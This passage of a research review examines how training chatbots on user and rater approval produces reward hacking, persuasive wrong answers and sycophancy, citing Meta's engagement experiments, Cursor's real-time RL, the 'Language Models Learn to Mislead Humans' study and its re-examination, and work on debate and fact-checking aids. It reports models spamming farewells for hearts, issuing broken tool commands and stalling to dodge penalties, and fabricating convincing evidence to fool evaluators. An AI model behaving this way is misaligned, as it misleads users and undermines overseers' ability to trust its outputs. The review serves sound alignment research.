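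Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages are an odd way to describe a Bradley-Terry score, which has no natural zero. The aggressive variant's drop of 0.25 is easier to interpret as a preference. If every answer had changed by that amount, about 56 out of 100 raters would pick the baseline's answer over the variant's. This real loss is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", because the variant with the 28% gain also lost the most helpfulness.

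Safety also declined. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, and the classifier learned to score refusals low. Filtering the training data for such cases helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

The training made the chatbot more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also began to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained variants ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one conversation with the aggressive variant, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot answered each message with another farewell.

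Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive variant, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself in this way. But the moderate variant's use of "bye" had already nearly tripled, so the same exploit seems to have occurred at both weights and was just easier to notice at the higher one. The team suggests, but had not tried, counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye is rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

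The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, even though users give hearts to factual answers they think are correct. No choice of weight could fix this. Han and colleagues concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta gave user signals a smaller role in a later project, a chatbot for the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of the chatbot, all based on Llama 3.1, with seven made before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

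The stated goal was engagement, which Meta measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active. The two measures need to be read together because depth can rise when a less active user leaves. If one user sends 10 messages and another sends 90, depth is 50, but if the first user stops using the product, it rises to 90.

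Each version went through the same cycle. Meta collected conversations with the current model and asked annotators which of two answers was more engaging. It trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on their choices and used it to select training answers and guide reinforcement learning. It then tested the new version on a random sample of users for seven days. Separate classifiers predicted five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. The annotators' preferences remained the main reward because the team could control their quality, while the user signals were still noisy after heavy filtering.

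The project also provides some evidence from real people of how quickly comparisons become outdated. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred answer 72.5% of the time in the September batch and 57.2% in the October batch. In live chats, where annotators talked with the character themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Adding the October data raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%, and to 64.4% in live chats. Engagement depth was also 10.6% higher when the team trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones.

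The table compares each deployed version with the version in use at the time. A win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old version's, on prompts from Meta's internal testers or from users.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
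| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight improved on both measures, but their detailed figures show seven improving on depth and only six on both. Breadth fell slightly in version 8, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Better training doesn't account for all the gains. Version 9 introduced pictures that users could request, and version 10 let the chatbot add them unprompted, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that version.

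Version 12 is the clearest case of overoptimization in the project. The reward model scored its answers to user prompts higher than those of any other version, but depth fell by 2.9%, with an error margin of 2.7 points. On internal prompts, it did worse than its predecessor. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had begun to produce answers the reward model couldn't score reliably, and had overfit to the user conversations in the reward model's training data.

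Afterwards the team decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for the 65% limit is thin. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful, although the team says that versions 13 to 15 kept to it. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 from the others much better, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the rest. This warning sign is based on a single failure and may not hold up, but a large disagreement between two test sets is a sensible reason to stop and investigate.

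It's less clear how much user signals contributed to the failure. Nie and colleagues don't say outright that they trained version 12 on thumbs, but they cite its failure and the biases of thumbs as reasons for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, which implies that those signals were part of the reward. They mainly attribute the failure to overfitting of the reward model and don't single out any signal. Scores from the thumbs-up classifier trended upward from version 7 to version 12, so thumbs apparently didn't clearly show that version 12 was worse.

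### Why Meta used thumbs only for ranking

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the thumbs data.

- **Delayed ratings.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and give it later to the concrete answer. The classifier therefore favors long answers over questions, even where a question was what made the good answer possible.
- **Thumbs at farewells.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The classifier learns to reward flattery, a problem that OpenAI also met in 2025 when it trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs.
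- **Uneven ratios across uses.** The balance of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs a lot between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A classifier can predict thumbs fairly well by detecting the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
- **Mood from earlier turns.** A user who was already happy is more likely to approve of the next answer, whatever it contains. The classifier puts too much weight on signs of that earlier mood.

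The first two biases also appeared with the love classifier, which favored goodbyes and halved the number of follow-up questions. The two projects used different products and partly different signals, so these biases seem to reflect how people generally give approval.

Meta kept the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers for a narrower job called rejection sampling. A model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model and the two classifiers help rank them, and the best one becomes a training example for the next version. If the best answer's score is below a threshold, Meta drops the prompt.

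Ranking removes some of the bias. All the candidates follow the same conversation, so the type of use and the user's earlier mood add about the same amount to each score and largely cancel. The threshold compares scores across prompts, so both biases would return if the thumbs scores counted toward it. Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with their preference model. When they picked the prompts with the lowest average scores to find difficult ones, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations generally score lower.

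The effects of farewells and answer length on the reward don't cancel, because the candidates differ in both. But ranking limits the damage. Choosing the best of four answers can make any kind of answer at most four times as common, so if 1% of a model's answers are needless goodbyes, they can make up at most 4% of the chosen ones. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

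The protection disappears if a developer repeats the ranking often enough. Two more rounds could raise the 4% to 16% and then 64%. This is a practical concern because, in the love experiment, Han and colleagues also trained by picking the best of four answers, but for about 10,000 steps. In the later project, the thumbs scores only supplemented another reward, and each new version had to pass a test with real users before the next round.

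Correcting the reward is sometimes not enough. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emoji by hiding them from the reward model, so that including them could not raise the reward. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because language models imitate the style of earlier messages and the conversations used as prompts were full of emoji. The team had to clean up the prompts as well.

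### Satisfaction, engagement and correctness

A user is satisfied if they liked the answer, and engaged if they keep using the product. The answer's correctness doesn't depend on the user. Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves and gets the right time in one line. They may be satisfied and close the app without reacting. If the time is obviously wrong, they write back to complain, and a classifier that predicts continued conversation counts this as a success.

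Hearts and thumbs-up are the closest measure of satisfaction, but they come only from people who react, and mostly when those people feel like reacting. Continued conversation measures engagement. The two signals can conflict, since a warm goodbye attracts hearts but makes another message less likely.

Using annotators doesn't guarantee a check on correctness either. In the social chatbot project, Meta asked them which answer was more engaging, a question on which people often disagree. A reward model trained on their choices matched a single annotator's verdict about 60% of the time, and 71% of the time when three annotators had been unanimous. Between versions 8 and 14, engagement mostly rose, but the chatbot's score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics rose slightly. Meta wasn't trying to build a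 good programmer, and the reward may not have caused the decline, but the engagement figures would not have shown it.

Some products have signals that are closer to correctness. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses. One useful signal is whether an edit stays in the code, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor ships a new version every five hours, and the training made edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Code that users keep can still contain a bug that nobody has noticed, so this signal too measures correctness only as far as users check.

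Cursor's model also learned to avoid bad scores without writing better code. According to the same summary, it issued broken tool commands, which let it escape the penalty for a poor result, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Meta's thumbs classifier, by contrast, scored questions too low even when they were useful.

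## Why approval can favor fluent but wrong answers

Cursor's users can keep code with a bug they haven't noticed, and annotators overlook errors too. So even a reward model that matches its raters perfectly on new answers can give a false answer a high score if the raters believed it.

The argument that this produces misleading models has four premises.

1. Raters approve some wrong answers because they miss the errors.
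2. They miss more errors when the answer is polished, meaning fluent, confident and well organized.
3. The reward model learns to predict the raters' verdicts, including the mistaken ones.
4. Training favors whatever raises the reward most easily, and polishing a wrong answer can be easier than getting it right.

If all four conditions hold, training makes wrong answers more convincing, and approval rises faster than accuracy. This happens even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of fooling anyone.

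### An invented example

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 70% of polished wrong answers and 40% of plain wrong answers. If a model gets half its questions right and its wrong answers are all plain, its approval rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%, or 65%. Training could improve its accuracy, its polish or both.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
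| At the start | 50% | 65% | 31% |
| More accurate | 60% | 70% | 23% |
| Wrong answers polished | 50% | 80% | 44% |
| Both changes | 60% | 82% | 34% |

Polishing the wrong answers raises approval by 15 points, while a ten-point gain in accuracy raises it by only 5. Without polishing, the model would have to answer 80% of its questions correctly to reach 80% approval. Once the wrong answers are polished, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises approval by only 2 points, because raters have more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

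In general,

approval = a × c + (1 − a) × w

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the approval rate for correct answers and w is the approval rate for wrong ones. An extra point of accuracy is worth c − w, so the incentive to be right depends on how well raters can tell the difference. An extra point of w is worth 1 − a, so the incentive to polish errors depends on how often the model is wrong. A model with 90% accuracy would gain only 3 points by polishing all its errors. The danger is therefore greatest on hard questions, which the model often gets wrong and raters struggle to check.

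### What raters miss

There is good evidence that raters miss errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They could search the web, and their verdicts matched those of carefully chosen expert-quality raters 75.1% of the time.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. Annotators marked the errors they found. The team then checked about 300 of the outputs carefully themselves, as a stand-in for experts. These figures leave out answers that refused the request:

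| Style | Factual errors, annotators | Factual errors, experts | Annotators' figure as a share of experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The annotators ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the experts. Cautious answers contained the fewest factual errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but annotators reported the most errors in them.

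The expert figures come from a small sample. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly over the five styles, each figure is based on roughly 6 to 14 errors, so chance may explain why the assertive answers appeared less accurate than the normal ones. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain why annotators reported only one error for every eleven that the experts found in assertive answers.

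Inattention doesn't explain it well either. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of annotators, Hosking and colleagues sometimes substituted an answer to a different prompt, and annotators rated it lower more than 97% of the time. Annotators also marked these answers as less factual, although the facts in them hadn't changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an overall impression first, and that this impression affects how they judge each kind of error.

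The instructions told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Judging by their pay, however, they had less than three minutes for each pair of answers and also had to look for several other kinds of error, which left little time to check facts.

Even when raters notice a factual error, they may give it little weight. Another group of annotators scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

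Different kinds of polish affect annotators differently. More complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors they reported. They gave longer answers higher overall scores until repetition became a problem. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of how people evaluate model answers, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. The second premise is therefore best supported for a confident tone, and it probably holds for some other surface features.

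### From verdicts to a reward

A reward model trained on many ratings could average out most of the raters' mistakes if those mistakes were random, but it can't average out a mistake that most raters share.

Jain and colleagues collected about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. By this rough estimate, about half of the mistakes that remained after the vote came from sentences that misled many raters at once or were hard for everyone. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not remove these mistakes, and a reward model that predicts the raters well would learn them.

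A reward model can also rate answers less accurately than its human raters do. A rater may look up a source before rating an answer, but the reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer. It has to predict the rating from that text alone, where tone is always available as a cue.

The fourth premise is the least certain, because polishing an answer is easier than getting it right only when the correct answer is hard to find. A policy that can find the correct answer may gain more by giving it. The KL penalty also reduces the gain from polishing, because it penalizes any change in how the policy writes.

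Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF favors an assertive tone. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when annotators rated their quality equally. But the models differ in size, training data and developer, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores. A proper test would have to compare the same model before and after RLHF.

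### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran such a test on two tasks.

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The team kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose an option and argue for it.

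The programming task used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 test cases each. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, and its programs counted as correct only if they passed every test.

Wen and colleagues used three rewards:

- **A task-specific reward model for QuALITY**, trained on people's verdicts about answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- **A general reward model for QuALITY**, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.
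- **A simple rule for APPS**, which gave a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the rule imitates this habit.

The APPS rule predicted human evaluators' approval better than actual correctness did. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness. This was close to the correlation between one evaluator and another, which was 0.63.

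After training, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. The evaluators had 3 minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

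| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last row gives the false positive rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general one and 18.3 on APPS. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

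False positives rose by 24 points, but approval rose by only 6. If correctness stayed level, the table implies that the share of correct answers evaluators approved fell by roughly 10 points. In that case, the training made both correct and wrong answers harder to judge, as well as making the wrong ones more persuasive.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the reward, so a few gullible evaluators don't account for the results. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds, up from 540).

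Wen and colleagues compared the models' answers before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into defending the other, which evaluators easily spotted. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, an incorrect program from the trained model passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

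In a control experiment, the team rewarded the models only for being correct and had evaluators judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false positives rose much less than under the other rewards. This supports the third premise because it suggests the misleading answers came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The re-examination

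Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the published code, intending to build on this work. For QuALITY with the general reward model, they reproduced the basic pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to two problems in the setup.

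The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It therefore couldn't check whether a quotation was real or the chosen option was right, and could only score how good the argument sounded. The task-specific reward model had the same problem during both training and use.

The policy received too little of the story because the code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened one. This is a model's estimate, though GPT-4o picked the correct option more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

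In the invented example, a model can raise its approval by being more accurate or more polished. These two problems made it nearly impossible to raise approval through accuracy. The policy mostly had to guess, and the judge couldn't tell whether it had guessed right, so there was little to improve except the argument.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts than Llama 2, and had the policy reason before answering instead of after. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

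Several things had changed at once, so they also ran the new model and prompts while again cutting the story short for the policy and hiding it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although this comparison can't separate the effect of showing the full story to the policy from that of showing it to the reward model.

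Chandna and colleagues also report that reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, had already disappeared in this last run. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and that could still happen in a run where accuracy hovers near chance. Checking would require people to judge the answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

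In the corrected run, too, the model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured whether those answers had become more convincing. Higher accuracy doesn't rule that out. In the invented example, a model could reach 72% accuracy and write every remaining wrong answer fluently, and its approval rate would be 84%.

Only one of the three settings received this full test. For the task-specific reward model, Chandna and colleagues rely on its having the same blind spot. For APPS, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS result.

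### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the re-examination published on the forum LessWrong, that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They argue that real raters don't have time to read a long article to verify every answer, so a judge without the article imitates realistic supervision. They add that popular reinforcement learning software often shortens its inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also point out that they never rewarded or prompted the models to deceive people.

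The human evaluators had only three minutes, which was too short to read the whole passage. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could read perhaps a fifth of it. But they could still search the passage for a quoted sentence, which a reward model without the passage can't do. In the earlier study that supplied the task-specific training data, human judges without the full story had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, but Wen and colleagues' reward models had no such tool.

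A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the policy couldn't read the story. Developers who want correct answers would normally give the model the information it needs. The original paper called its pipeline standard and didn't discuss either limitation, although a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the passage.

The control experiment slightly supports Wen and colleagues. When they rewarded the policy for correctness, it answered more reading questions correctly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy had at least some room to improve, but the flawed reward didn't improve it.

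The QuALITY figures are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF because the judge couldn't verify answers and the policy usually couldn't find them. A developer with a reasonable setup should expect a smaller effect. The APPS result is stronger evidence because the cuts were less severe and human evaluators approved many more faulty programs. But the APPS reward was a hand-written rule based on two easy tests, not a reward model trained on human ratings.

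Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behavior has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. But they object to using this experiment to measure how often it happens with trained annotators.

Both sides also agree that a judge who can't check an answer will reward one that merely sounds right. Developers therefore have to consider whether the policy has the information to answer correctly, whether raters have the time and sources to check the answer, and whether the reward model receives the same information the raters saw.

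### Helping raters check

Better checking can change the incentive even if raters still miss some errors. In the invented example, suppose it lowered approval of polished wrong answers from 70% to 50%. Polishing would then add 5 points of approval, the same as a ten-point gain in accuracy. If approval of polished wrong answers fell below 50%, the accuracy gain would raise approval more than polishing would.

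Jain and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on how to help human raters. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its rating and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the human raters.

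The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for these sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of showing the fact-checker's work to people judging the difficult sentences. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked best. It raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, about 38 more correct verdicts than without help. These extra verdicts all had to come from the 280 difficult sentences, which implies that the assisted raters got about 85% of those sentences right.

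Showing the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence worked less well, because raters relied on the fact-checker too much. Evidence alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This fits the second premise, since an AI explanation can also be fluent but wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the assistant every time, which would defeat the purpose of using human raters.

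The evidence also stopped helping raters as they gained practice, and the forms of assistance that pushed them toward a verdict began to make their ratings worse. A developer would have to keep testing whether the assistance still works.

Other attempts have done less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges in which the assisted groups had no overall advantage. In one of them, people received research guidelines written by a language model, and experts considered many of them unhelpful. The team was also trying to beat a model that was already highly accurate, which leaves people little to add. Similarly, Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

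Debate is a more promising form of critique. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, so each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, even a polished one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge, and found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, for people who held mainstream views, and smaller for skeptics, who might have needed the help more.

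*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used expert-level questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Its human judges improved after a debate, especially those who had been unsure beforehand, and the verdicts they were highly confident in afterwards were more reliable. This suggests that people can get better at judging answers outside their expertise, though ten discoveries are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

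*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) discusses using debate to label answers for training. It cites earlier work that tested debate and three other forms of oversight and found that all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Training could also reduce the benefit of giving raters better evidence. Jain and colleagues took their sentences from ordinary Gemini answers, not from a policy trained to pass their raters' checks. Raters with search results would catch a false date that they could check in any encyclopedia, but they would have more trouble with a confident claim about something the web barely covers. If they approved such claims often enough, a policy trained on their ratings could learn to make more of them.

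## Flattery and manipulation learned from user approval

People sometimes approve a wrong answer because they missed the error, and sometimes because it was what they wanted to hear. Training a model on the second kind of approval can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users and flatters them more than it should.

### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a user is sure their planned café will make money, but the rent in their budget is higher than the sales they expect. A sycophantic answer praises the plan and doesn't mention the rent.

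A persuasive error can look like sycophancy. If the model misreads the budget and argues fluently that the café will be profitable, the user gets the same bad advice, but the model would have given it to a user who doubted the café too. A warm answer might acknowledge how much work went into the plan and still point out that the rent is too high. In deliberate deception, the model has worked out that the café will lose money and tells the user the opposite to get a good rating. Sycophancy can involve deception but doesn't have to, because a model can pick up a habit of agreeing without any aim to mislead.

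*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines an answer as sycophantic if the user has given a cue about what they think or want, the answer has shifted toward that cue, and the shift has made the answer worse. Three annotators applied these conditions to 48 conversations, and any two of them agreed 86% of the time.

### Users as judges of their own plans

An annotator who reads the café budget has no stake in the café, but the user may have spent months on the plan and probably thinks it is good. The user is therefore a less independent judge of whether an answer's criticism is fair.

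This is a problem even for users who don't want praise. Suppose 20% of people believe a false claim, and everyone prefers the answer that matches their own belief. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators would favor the false answer only about 6% of the time. But someone whose question assumes the claim is true almost certainly believes it, and so does nearly everyone else who asks that question, so collecting more of their ratings won't correct the mistake.

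In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but did not test, that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Lambert mentions the same concern in connection with Schulman's work. Shapira and colleagues also note that independent annotators may favor a supportive answer on the user's behalf.

A conversation also contains a good deal of information about the user, whereas the model usually has none about the annotator who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can therefore adapt to individual users' weaknesses, but can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

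### Agreement in preference data

The best-known early evidence that preference data reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparisons using 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was, then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

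They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the team had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

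But agreement is often the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The paper compared Anthropic's data with votes from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The margins in the last two rows are the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share that were less agreeable.

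| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for agreeing with users who are right, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue weakens the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. But Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement even more strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. These voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture about users as judges. It isn't a proper test, because the datasets also differ in prompts, raters and instructions.

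### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer optimizes against it. Shapira and colleagues work this out from the formula for the optimal policy. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, as before, the result is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average exp(r/β) of agreeing answers) / (average exp(r/β) of correcting answers)

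Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 10% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 14% at β = 0.5 and to 45% at β = 0.1. Training amplifies only agreement that already occurs, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

Rare high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose answers that agree with the user usually score 0.1 points below corrections, but one in a hundred scores 1 point above them. Gentle training (β = 1) lowers the share of agreeing answers from 10% to 9%, while stronger training (β = 0.1) raises it from 10% to 96%. A developer who tested only gentle training could conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

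Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

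Optimizing against a reward model can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback toward what they liked. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

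Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the first example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the advantage exactly and keep agreement at 10%. They haven't tried this in training. The penalty requires a detector for both the false belief and the agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

A model can also become more sycophantic without any human ratings. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied Olmo 3, which was trained partly with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer a large Qwen 3 model's answers to a tiny one's. When the 7-billion-parameter Olmo answered a question correctly and was then told it was wrong, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

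The training pairs never showed a model giving in to a user. But the large Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and Olmo seems to have picked up this difference from answers that looked neutral. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels in those pairs, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. In Tülu 3, whose developers used answers from many models, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. A rise in sycophancy after preference training therefore does not by itself show that human approval caused it.

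AI feedback can favor agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, using grading rules that either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. For all 20 values, emphasis produced more inappropriate agreement than suppression did (39.9% compared with 36.9% on average). But they had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

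### Whether people prefer a flattering model

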